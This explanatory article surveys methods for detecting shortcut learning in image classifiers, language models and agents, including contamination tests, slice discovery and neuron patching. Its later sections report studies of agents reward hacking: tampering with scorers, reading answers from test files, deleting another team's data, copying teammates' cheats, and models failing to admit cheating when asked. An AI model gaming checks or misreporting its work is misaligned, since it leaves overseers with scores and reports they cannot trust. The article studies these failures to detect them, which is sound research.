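To test the idea, the researchers planted two kinds of cue in 30% of the images of two classes. One was an easily visible line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, like a marker on an X-ray. The other was a pattern of faint noise over the whole image, different for each class and hard for people to notice, like the distortion of a camera lens. A search based on what a small network can learn could in principle find either.

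In another version of the search, researchers stop training an ordinary network early and group the examples of each class by its outputs. In a set of waterbird photographs, for instance, a network that has learned only the background will be confident about the birds on water and wrong about most of those on land. The smaller group will then consist mostly of birds on land, whose background misleads the network, and researchers can find them without labelling any backgrounds.

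Both versions assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended solution. The watermarks in the experiments by Marty and colleagues are a counterexample, because they were harder to learn than the digits' shapes. A small network, or one stopped early, would have learned the shapes first, so the search would have treated the intended solution as the shortcut.

The search can also go wrong when there is no shortcut, because a small network will always solve the easier examples and fail on the rest. Waterbirds half hidden by reeds could end up in the smaller group just because they are harder to recognize. A person still has to examine the groups and test whether a cue explains the difference.

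### Groups with shared errors

Slice discovery starts from a model's mistakes and looks for slices on which the model does badly. A slice is a group of examples with something in common, such as waterbirds on land. Researchers don't need to know in advance what the examples have in common.

*Domino* (2022) does this in two steps. It first uses a model trained on images and text together to convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of several groups and estimates which group each image came from. The mixture model uses the embeddings, the true labels and the predictions of the model being diagnosed, so it tends to group images that look alike and on which that model makes the same mistake.

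Because the embeddings also represent text, the system can search for a phrase that matches a group, such as "bird in a forest". It needs only the outputs of the model it examines, so people can use it on a commercial model whose inner workings are secret.

A slice is useful only if the model does worse on it than elsewhere and its examples have something recognisable in common. *Domino* introduced a way to test both conditions on a large scale and did better than earlier methods. The paper left three problems for later work: slices on which the model does only slightly worse, fields with few suitable pre-trained models and little data that pairs inputs with text, and whether the descriptions help people fix anything.

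Slice discovery relies on the shortcut causing errors in the available data. In DeGrave and colleagues' first COVID-19 dataset, cues that identified the source collection gave the right answer for nearly every held-out scan, so there were few errors to group. A search on scans from elsewhere would have found more errors.

Shared errors may also have a cause other than a shortcut. If a model does badly on photographs taken at night, it may have relied on a daytime cue, or the animals may be too dark to see. Researchers can edit the lighting or the background of the photographs in the discovered slice to find out which explanation is right.

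### Using different models to search a dataset

The methods so far mostly examine one model, so they can find only shortcuts which that model has learned. Shortcut hull learning, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Nature Communications* in July 2025, examines the dataset instead. It aims to identify all the cues that would be enough to solve the task, using a set of models with different built-in biases.

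The method describes shortcuts in the language of probability. A simple way to express the idea is to treat a cue as a function *c* of the input *X*. The cue is enough to solve the dataset if knowing its value leaves no uncertainty about the label *Y*:

H(Y | c(X)) = 0,

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the stars and moons example, shape, location and size all satisfy this condition. They are different properties of the pictures, but within the dataset they divide the pictures into the same two groups. No statistic calculated from the labels can therefore show which of them a model ought to use. A dataset is free of shortcuts in this sense only if every cue that satisfies the condition is part of the intended solution.

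Nobody can list every possible function of an image, so the method relies on models to find the cues. A network that connects every pixel to every unit may solve the stars and moons by location, and a convolutional network may solve them by size. If S_m is the set of cues that model *m* can find, the whole collection of models finds

S_1 ∪ S_2 ∪ … ∪ S_n,

the set of cues that at least one model found. Adding a model can only enlarge this set or leave it unchanged.

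Zhou and colleagues used the method to build a dataset that tests whether networks can recognise global properties of an image, specifically topological ones such as whether a figure is connected or has a hole. A small patch of an image usually isn't enough to determine these properties, but an ordinary dataset might contain local cues that reveal them. On the new dataset, from which shortcuts had been removed, convolutional networks did better than transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. This was unexpected because many researchers had considered convolutional networks weak at global tasks.

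The conclusion depends on whether the models together could find every cue. A collection of only convolutional networks would miss location in the stars and moons dataset, because they cannot use it there. They would find size, and researchers who then made all the shapes the same size might declare the dataset free of shortcuts. A fully connected network could still classify the shapes by location. The cues that the models find are therefore a minimum, and a new type of network can reveal more.

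The condition above also excludes cues that work for only some of the examples. The source tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, so no classifier could have solved the dataset with the tag alone, yet the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. A search for sufficient cues would have to allow for such partial cues too, and a large collection of photographs may contain a great many.

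## How can shortcuts be diagnosed in language models and agents?

Researchers usually knew the training data for the classifiers in the earlier sections, so they could identify the i.i.d. tests. They can rarely do this for large language models, because developers train them on vast amounts of text and do not disclose all of it. A test question may be new to the model, resemble thousands of training examples, or appear in the training data word for word with its answer.

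A language model can answer a question correctly from memory, by using a surface cue, or by working through the information in the question. When benchmark questions leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can answer them from memory. Memory helps only with questions the model has seen, or close versions of them, whereas a shortcut helps with any question that contains the cue. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the test in ways that should affect each differently.

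| Change to the test | If the model relies on memory | If it relies on a surface cue | If it works the answer out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same source | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| An edit that reverses the right answer but keeps the cue | Old answer | Old answer | New answer |
| Removing information the answer needs | Accuracy holds if the question is still recognisable | Accuracy holds if the cue remains | Accuracy falls to chance |

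Real models may combine all three, and no single row is decisive. An edited question can also be harder than the original, as in the dispute over letter-string analogies.

### New questions can carry old cues

A model can't recite memorised answers if every test uses newly generated questions, but it can still use a pattern that the generator puts into all of them. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined CLADDER, a program that writes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect and calculates the answers. They used it to make 9,866 new questions.

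Many questions in the CLADDER benchmark give the probability of an outcome without a treatment and then with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase or decrease the outcome. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to answer correctly, even when the question contains seven numbers. A random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, averaged 87% when trained on superficial features of the questions, about the same as current language models. An earlier analysis had rated CLADDER among the benchmarks least open to such shortcuts.

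Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a formal solution requires. When they removed either the background conditions or the description of which variables affect which, or both, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the numbers, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above guessing.

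As in the options-only tests, a capable model might infer some of what is missing, so these results don't prove that it uses the generator's patterns. Another test gives stronger evidence of reliance on superficial details. The researchers deleted one word or part of a word at a time and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question reduced accuracy from 100% to about zero. On a nearly identical question, accuracy was only 8% before they deleted anything.

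They think many models have probably seen CLADDER data in training, because copies are widespread and newer models do better. But newer models are also more capable in general, which could explain their better results. Four open models that had probably not seen the data scored between 52% and 64%, and all exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 examples. This shows that exposure could produce high scores, but it doesn't establish that it did so for the commercial models.

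On CounterBench, an independent test of causal reasoning, the frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to guessing, while the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1%. If the frontier models relied on the same cues as the random forest, their success on CLADDER should have carried over too. Clarke and colleagues infer that the frontier models use different cues. Near-chance scores from every frontier model could also mean that something about CounterBench's wording or labels causes them to answer incorrectly.

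### Changing the fact that matters

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most language models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. A short distance usually favours walking, but here that surface cue conflicts with an unstated requirement.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even a right answer doesn't show whether a model used a shortcut. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash to get a car washed, a model may answer "drive" because the car must be there, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to all such questions. Asking about going there to buy a gift card distinguishes the two, since the right answer is then "walk".

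The researchers built 100 pairs of this kind, called CORE-100. In the "active" version of each pair, an unstated constraint rules out the action that the cue suggests. In the "removed" version, a small edit lifts the constraint, for example by changing the object to be carried from a couch that is too heavy to a lamp. Five people judged every version of 141 candidate scenarios. The researchers kept only the scenarios where at least four of the five agreed on the better action and two auditors confirmed that the edit had changed nothing else. Ten models chose between two options, seven times for each version.

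Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint is absent. Its selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always answers "drive" scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows five of the ten models.

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
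| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

A test with only the active versions would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, but by selectivity it came fourth. All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one, so a standard test would have overrated every one of them. Averaging accuracy over both versions shows by how much: the active score exceeds the average by

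½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)],

or about 11 percentage points for GPT-5.4. The human figures are somewhat flattering, because the same ratings decided which scenarios to keep.

Questions like the original one, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. Across all ten models, p_A was 0.73 for these questions and at least 0.92 for those with other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

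To see how the cue and the constraint combine, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven models whose output probabilities they could read. They measured the preference for walking as s = log p(walk) − log p(drive), and compared the car wash with an ordinary trip to a coffee shop. A model that treated the constraint as decisive would prefer driving at every distance. Instead, the two curves had similar shapes:

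s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee shop(d) + δ,

where *d* is the distance and δ a roughly constant shift towards driving. In six of the models, the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The original question alone would have made it look like the one model that respected the constraint.

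The grader can also make errors. When GPT-5.4 graded answers using instructions that named the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on the versions with the constraint removed. With neutral instructions, it graded all 480 answers in the sample correctly.

Older collections of rewritten questions, such as Shortcut Suite (2024), are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Even the models tested in CORE-100 date from July 2026 or earlier, so its paired design will probably stay useful longer than its scores.

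### Shortcut neurons

Researchers who have access to a model's internal activity can also look for the part of the network that inflates its score. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, deliberately contaminated some models so that they would know the right diagnosis:

1. They trained copies of two open models, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 25,000 examples. Some sets included half of the test questions from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, and others did not.
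2. They gave the contaminated and clean copies the same questions, and measured how much the activity of each neuron differed.
3. They replaced the activity of groups of 512 neurons with that of the original model, a technique called activation patching. They looked for groups where this lowered the contaminated copy's accuracy but not the clean copy's.
4. They took the 5,000 highest-ranking neurons, just over 1% of each network, and patched them in every model they wanted to check.

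The score for a group of neurons in the third step is

C = (a_con − a′_con) + 1 − (a_clean − a′_clean),

where *a* is accuracy before patching and *a′* accuracy after it. A group with no effect scores 1. If patching cuts the contaminated copy from 80% to 30% and leaves the clean one unchanged, the score is 1.5.

The table shows the results for LLaMA2-7B. The last column gives accuracy on a different mathematics dataset, which the researchers treated as uncontaminated.

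| Added training | GSM8K before patching | GSM8K after patching | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% |
| General instructions only | 20.2% | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% | 23.7% |
| Paraphrased test questions, once | 33.4% | 20.5% | 23.3% |
| GSM8K's official training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% | 24.6% |

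Patching brought the contaminated scores much closer to those on the other dataset. Patching the same neurons also lowered a heavily contaminated model's score on a different benchmark, MAWPS, from 83.2% to 38.5%. Rewording a test protects only weakly against contamination, since training on the paraphrased questions still raised the score on the original wording from 18.5% to 33.4%.

Patching could pull any retrained model back towards the original and so erase real learning. The model trained on general instructions hardly changed, which is evidence against this. The result for the model trained on the official training questions is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues attribute its loss of 6.5 points to familiarity with the benchmark's format, but it may also have lost some skill in arithmetic. They use "shortcut" for both memorised answers and familiarity with the format, and the method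 does not separate the two.

A hospital or regulator would need access to a commercial model's internal activity and a clean earlier version to use this method on it. The important neurons also differed greatly between LLaMA and Mistral, so researchers would have to search for them again in each type of network.

### When does a model settle on its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model has taken a shortcut, it may settle on the answer early and then write steps that only appear to lead there. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, looked for this pattern in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They created shortcuts in mathematics and coding problems in three ways:

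- The prompt stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value, which was correct.
- During training, an unexplained pattern gave the answer away. In mathematics, for example, each question's number in the list was also its answer.
- During training, a faulty checker rewarded some wrong answers. In mathematics, it accepted any multiple of five.

The second and third used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The researchers counted a response as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or loophole present and failed once they removed it.

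To find out when a model settled on its answer, they cut its reasoning off after each step and inserted a marker that forced it to answer at once. They measured how concentrated its probabilities were:

confidence = Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the probability of the *i*-th possible next word or word fragment. The value is zero when one option has all the probability, and more negative when many options are likely. Plotted against progress through the reasoning, confidence tended to rise gradually in ordinary responses but was often high from the start in shortcut ones.

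The researchers compared this signal with a GPT-4o monitor that read only the written reasoning. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flags, and its maximum is 1.

| Task and shortcut | Monitor reading the text | Early confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated hint | 0.64 | 0.73 |
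| Mathematics, hidden pattern | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Code, stated hint | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, hidden pattern | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The method worked well for shortcuts the model had learned in training, but not for stated hints in code. If half of the responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.67, so the scores near 0.6 may be no better than this baseline. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers tuned its threshold on validation data but did not tune the monitor.

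A model can also become confident early without using a shortcut, because the question is easy or because it has memorised the answer. Zhang and colleagues made the first cause less likely by keeping only difficult mathematics questions, but anyone who used the method on ordinary questions would have to account for both. They would also need access to the model's probabilities partway through its reasoning.

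### Does written reasoning show what a model used?

The text monitor's poor results suggest that written reasoning can omit the cue that determined the answer. Asking the models directly did not help much either. In most of Zhang and colleagues' settings, models reported less confidence in answers reached by a shortcut, even though their internal probabilities had settled early.

Agents often write more openly about what they are doing. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which agents gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes where they exploited a flaw in their task. Thaman suggests that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so a reader may find a justification instead of an admission. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026),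 Constantin reported that all five frontier models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and most would not admit it when asked.

A trace that describes an exploit is therefore good evidence that the model considered it, especially if its actions match, but a trace without any mention of one is only weak evidence that there was none. As with attribution maps, confirming what the model used requires an edit, such as removing the suspected hint or loophole and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

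### Agents that satisfy the checker without doing the task

An agent's developers often score its work automatically, for example by running tests on the code it writes. The agent may then pass the tests without doing the work. This is one form of reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each agent's published rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Rates also varied greatly among Google's models. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

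*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test whose scenarios cover 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That is a different fault from rewriting a test, so a single cheating rate does not show what a model tends to do wrong. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which stops developers from training on them but makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the scenarios represent real work.

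Shortcuts can inflate scores considerably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. When the instructions didn't warn against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The pass rate also counted runs in which models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from files in the test system.

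This kind of cheating and an ordinary shortcut can both produce a passing score, but they are different faults. The network that recognised pneumonia patients by their hospital had learned a cue, and nothing suggests that it represented the difference between that cue and the disease. An agent games a task knowingly, in the sense used here, if it has information about what the user wants and what the checker accepts, and exploits the difference, whether or not it is conscious. The same tests should usually give different results for the two faults.

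| Test | Learned cue | Knowing exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cue but leave the checker alone | Answers change | Little change while the loophole stays open |
| Close the loophole | Little change | The agent does the task, fails, or finds another loophole |
| Forbid the exploit in the instructions | Little change | Often less cheating |
| Read the reasoning | Often no mention of the cue | Often some discussion of the checker or the exploit |

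Kouremetis's results fit the right-hand column fairly well. A strict warning that listed forbidden behaviour reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system, which a fixed response to a cue would not easily explain. By contrast, when Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, list preconditions or break down the goal, selectivity improved reliably in only one of 12 comparisons, and only slightly. However, Kouremetis's warnings increased cheating in four models, so a model's response to instructions is not a reliable test.

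Training can also turn an exploit into a habit. A model rewarded for producing multiples of five may later produce them without any sign of considering what the checker accepts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports another mixed case from 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when that cheat had been accepted. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which suggests they were not only calculating what would pass.

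These experiments also show that how often agents cheat depends on the situation as well as the model. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A model that does well in single-agent tests could therefore cheat much more in a team.

Agents are easier to diagnose than classifiers in one respect, because many exploits leave a record of commands and edited files. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a language model that judged coding agents' work was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating, while additional hidden tests helped only slightly. Ambiguous cases still need human judgement. Efroni avoids using a judge by planting loopholes that software can monitor, much as Adebayo and colleagues planted tags in X-rays. This method reliably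 counts how often agents use the planted loopholes, but it would miss any others they find.

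## Why is there no common method?

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that researchers were exploring various approaches to shortcut learning "without a commonly accepted strategy". They hoped that a simple procedure would emerge from the many o.o.d. tests and replace the i.i.d. test as the standard.

No method for detecting shortcuts has become standard. In April 2026, Cajas and colleagues still described detection methods as fragmented. A month later, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that researchers lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Both groups had some reason to stress these gaps, because the first was proposing a software package to fill them and the second a definition. But the methods in the earlier sections do differ widely in what they need and what they can establish, and most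 medical imaging studies use none of them.

Researchers now share more resources than they did in 2020, including broad surveys, packages that run many detectors at once, and protocols for comparing methods that remove shortcuts. Some of the remaining obstacles to a common method are practical, but the first would exist even with unlimited data and computing power.

### The same data can contain different shortcuts

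Suppose two teams want to sort photographs of birds into "water" and "land". One team means the type of bird, and the other means the habitat in the photograph.

| Photograph | Label for type of bird | Label for habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on a pond | Water | Water |
| Duck in a wood | Water | Land |
| Robin over a lake | Land | Water |
| Robin in a wood | Land | Land |

If the collection contains only ducks on ponds and robins in woods, the two teams have identical files. A network that learns to use the background has learned a shortcut for the first team but the intended solution for the second, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out with a similar example. A program that examines only the photographs, the labels and the network receives the same input from both teams, so it must give both the same result, which will be wrong for at least one of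 them.

Adding photographs of ducks in woods would help, but only because the person who labels them specifies what the team wants the model to learn. More photographs like the existing ones would not provide that information.

Developers can rarely state their intention in full, though doing so would avoid the problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people use machine learning. Developers can usually state part of their intention, for example that the hospital should not affect the diagnosis. They can't always use human judgement as the standard either, because in medicine they may want a model to do better than people. If such a model uses a feature that no doctor knows about, the feature may be a new sign of disease or a trace of the scanner.

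The labels can also conflict with what the model is intended to learn. Geirhos and colleagues describe a tool that Amazon developed to identify strong job candidates from their résumés. Trained on past human decisions, it learned to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. A test set with labels from the same past decisions would have rewarded this preference, even if its résumés came from a different year or office.

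Developers sometimes plant a cue on purpose. An owner can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret pattern, and that response can later help prove who made the model. An attacker can use a similar technique to plant a fault. A detector might find both patterns, but telling them apart would require knowing who planted them and why.

Researchers with different aims can still measure a network's reliance on a cue in the same way, provided that someone has identified the cue. If the two bird teams replace the background in a photograph and the network's answer changes, both learn that the network relies on the background. They disagree only about whether this is a fault, which depends on what each team intended the network to learn.

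### Different names and definitions

Researchers have studied the problem separately as shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders, often without defining the terms. Steinmann and colleagues' survey compares seven earlier surveys: two on vision, two on language, one on medical imaging and two on machine learning in general. Only the two general surveys gave a definition, and by Steinmann and colleagues' count, neither covered detection. The three that did were each limited to language or medical imaging. This count slightly understates the coverage in Geirhos and colleagues' article, which has a section on detecting shortcuts with out-of-distribution tests.

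The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, adds distributionally robust optimisation, invariant risk minimisation and simplicity bias to the list of names, and notes that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. The names are not exact synonyms, since distributionally robust optimisation is a way of training a model for the worst case, while simplicity bias is a tendency of networks to learn simple features. But someone who searched for only one name would miss much of the relevant work.

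Different definitions cause more trouble than different names, because they can give different verdicts on the same model. Li, Gai and Zhang distinguish three kinds of definition:

- A shortcut is a feature that gives high accuracy on i.i.d. data but fails when the distribution changes.
- A shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and which is therefore unreliable once the process that generates the data changes.
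- A shortcut is a brittle feature, which someone can disrupt by making small, deliberate changes to the input.

The three definitions can classify the same feature differently, as the chest tube shows. By the first, a network that detects collapsed lungs by the tube has a shortcut only once someone tests it on untreated patients. By the second, the tube is a shortcut whichever patients the test uses, because it is a result of the diagnosis. By the third, it may not be a shortcut, because slight changes to the pixels would not hide such a large object.

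Li, Gai and Zhang add a definition of their own, which compares two features. In their example, the intended feature is whether a handwritten digit is below five, and the other feature is its colour. For each feature *k*, they take pairs of images that differ in *k* but agree in the other feature, and calculate

S_k = average of (same answer − same label),

where "same answer" is 1 if the model gives both images the same answer and 0 if it does not, and "same label" works likewise. The shortcut bias is

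(S_digit − S_colour) / 2.

A network that uses only colour gives different answers for two low digits in different colours, though the answers should be the same, so S_colour is 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer for a low and a high digit in the same colour, though the answers should differ, so S_digit is 1 − 0 = 1. Its bias is 1, the maximum. A network that uses only the digit scores 0 on both kinds of pair and has a bias of 0.

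This is a clear measure of wrongful reliance when someone has already named the two features, but it works less well as a general definition. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that if an intended feature exists, any model that gets some but not all answers right has a shortcut. For a task with two classes, they count any two-valued function of the input as a feature. The model's own answers are such a function, and they qualify as a shortcut with a bias of 1 whenever the model gets some members of a class right and others wrong. Having a shortcut then means little more than making mistakes, including mistakes on blurred pictures that nobody would attribute to a shortcut.

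### What each method takes for granted

Every detector also relies on some assumption about how shortcuts behave. These assumptions are often reasonable, but users may not know they are making them.

| Method | Assumption | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | The cue lies in the part that remains | Code words that give the label only in combination |
| Test on outside data | The cue changes from place to place | Chest tubes, which hospitals everywhere use |
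| Grouping of attribution maps | The shortcut affects some images and not others | A source tag in every picture of a class |
| Small or briefly trained network | The shortcut is easier to learn than the intended solution | Watermarks that are harder to learn than the shapes of digits |
| Search for shared errors | The shortcut causes errors in the available data | COVID-19 test scans from the same two collections as the training scans |

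Some of these assumptions conflict. Methods that look for outliers can miss a cue that dominates a model's behaviour, while methods that rank features by how well they predict the label can miss a cue that works for only a few examples. A user who does not know what kind of shortcut to expect has no good reason to choose one type of method over the other.

A detector for network traffic shows how an assumption can slip in. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, studied networks that identify applications or malware from encrypted internet traffic. These networks can learn to recognise an application by timestamps that happen to identify it in one dataset. To find such cues, the researchers extract every field from the data packets and measure how well each one predicts the label. Their measure is adjusted mutual information:

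AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I]).

Here I is the amount by which knowing the field *X* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*, E[I] is the reduction expected by chance, and H is entropy. A score near 0 means that the field gives no more information about the label than expected by chance, and a score of 1 means that it determines the label. People then examine the highest-scoring fields and judge which have no proper connection to the task.

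The researchers look only at the top of the list, arguing that a model can exploit a field only if the field and the label are statistically dependent. This can miss shortcuts, because a weakly dependent field can rank low, and two fields can predict the label together when neither does alone. For example, each of the code words that Feng and colleagues added to pairs of sentences would score about zero.

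Training settings can also affect whether an assumption holds. In Li, Gai and Zhang's experiments, the network learned colour quickly and the digits later. Adding random noise to the images made it depend more on colour, and training on smaller batches made it depend less on colour. A search that stops training early could therefore give different results on the same data for reasons unrelated to the cue.

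### No list of right answers

Researchers do not know in advance which shortcuts a real model has learned, so they test detection methods on shortcuts they planted themselves, as Adebayo and colleagues did with tags and stripes.

Cajas and colleagues tested their package, ShortKit-ML, on artificial data. The package contains 20 detection methods, and they benchmarked the 13 that need only a model's representation of each image, which is a long list of numbers. They generated representations from random numbers, assigned them to two imaginary groups of patients, and shifted some of the numbers in opposite directions for the two groups. When the shift was zero, the groups did not differ, so any detection was a false alarm.

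Three detectors raised false alarms on all of these null datasets. One looks for a main direction that separates the groups, another looks for a small part of the representation that is enough for a prediction, and the third compares how often each group receives a positive prediction. A fourth detector, which compares the groups' geometry, raised false alarms on all of them when the representations had 256 numbers or more, and a fifth, which analyses frequencies, did so at 512.

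On real X-rays, a smaller share of detectors flags a shortcut once those that always raise an alarm are excluded. Cajas and colleagues examined seven pre-trained networks with 2,000 scans from CheXpert, a large public collection. Depending on the network, between 6 and 8 of the 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex. Without the three that always raise an alarm, the count was between 3 and 5 of 10. On a second collection, MIMIC-CXR, it fell from 5 or 6 of 13 to 2 or 3 of 10. The researchers also tested known links between sex and attributes such as blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and there 7 of the 10 remaining detectors still raised an alarm.

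Even the lower counts are hard to interpret. The frequency detector flagged sex in every CheXpert network, and at least some of these networks produce representations longer than 512 numbers, so that detector may also need to be excluded, which would leave 2 to 4 of 9. The geometric detector flagged nothing in CheXpert, even though it flagged every long null dataset. Error rates on random numbers are therefore a poor guide to error rates on X-rays, and nobody knows how many of the remaining detections are correct.

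Cajas and colleagues recommend relying on agreement between detectors. In the artificial data, requiring 7 of 12 to agree removed all false alarms and still caught shifts of half a standard deviation or more. Since 3 of the 7 votes were automatic, the rule in effect required 4 of the other 9. They list calibrating such thresholds better as their most immediate next step. A correct detection would also show only that the networks encode sex, and they treat it as a reason to investigate further.

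Delzer and Bender's study shows what happens when researchers try to find and fix shortcuts with little data. They used five image datasets. In four of them, they controlled how strongly a cue predicted the label:

- In Squares, an artificial dataset, the intended feature is the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- In Smiling, made from photographs of celebrities, the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
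- In Blond, which uses photographs from the same collection, the cue is the person's sex.
- In Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer, the cue is the colour cast of each hospital's images.

They made two versions of each, with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the first, the cue matched the label in 98% of both classes. In the second, 98% of one class had the same cue value, while the other class was evenly split. The fifth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. It already contained a cue, because growing follicles are usually larger, though size is not a valid criterion for the stage.

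The problem barely showed on standard tests. A network trained on the first version of Camelyon17 classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, but it managed 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from every combination of class and hospital.

The researchers then compared five methods for correcting the networks. All except counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) need to know which group each image belongs to, such as "cancer, hospital A". CFKD edits an image until the network changes its answer, and a judge decides whether the edit changed the intended feature. If it did not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The table shows each method's accuracy averaged over the groups, with the true groups given to the methods that need them. The last column shows whether the researchers could find usable groups with SpRAy, the method that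 sorts attribution maps.

| Dataset | Cue tied to | Before correction | Best result | Usable groups from SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Both classes | 51.1% | 94.5% (CFKD) | Yes |
| Squares | One class | 68.1% | 92.4% (RR-ClArC) | Yes |
| Smiling | Both classes | 51.3% | 79.6% (CFKD) | Yes |
| Smiling | One class | 59.4% | 86.6% (CFKD) | No |
| Blond | Both classes | 72.7% | 79.1% (CFKD) | No |
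| Blond | One class | 76.2% | 87.2% (CFKD) | No |
| Camelyon17 | Both classes | 55.3% | 81.3% (RR-ClArC) | No |
| Camelyon17 | One class | 75.4% | 81.8% (DFR) | Yes |
| Follicles | Natural cue | 72.5% | 83.9% (CFKD) | Yes |

CFKD ranked first in six of the nine cases. RR-ClArC, which trains a network to ignore the direction in its representation that corresponds to the cue, was second overall. Neither helped on the second version of Camelyon17. The best method there was DFR, which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.

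The ranking calls for some caution. Bender helped develop CFKD, which in these experiments used a network trained on balanced data as its judge, in place of a human expert. The other methods had no such judge, though they did have the true groups. DFR had to reuse images the network had already trained on, because setting others aside would have left less training data for every method. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective.

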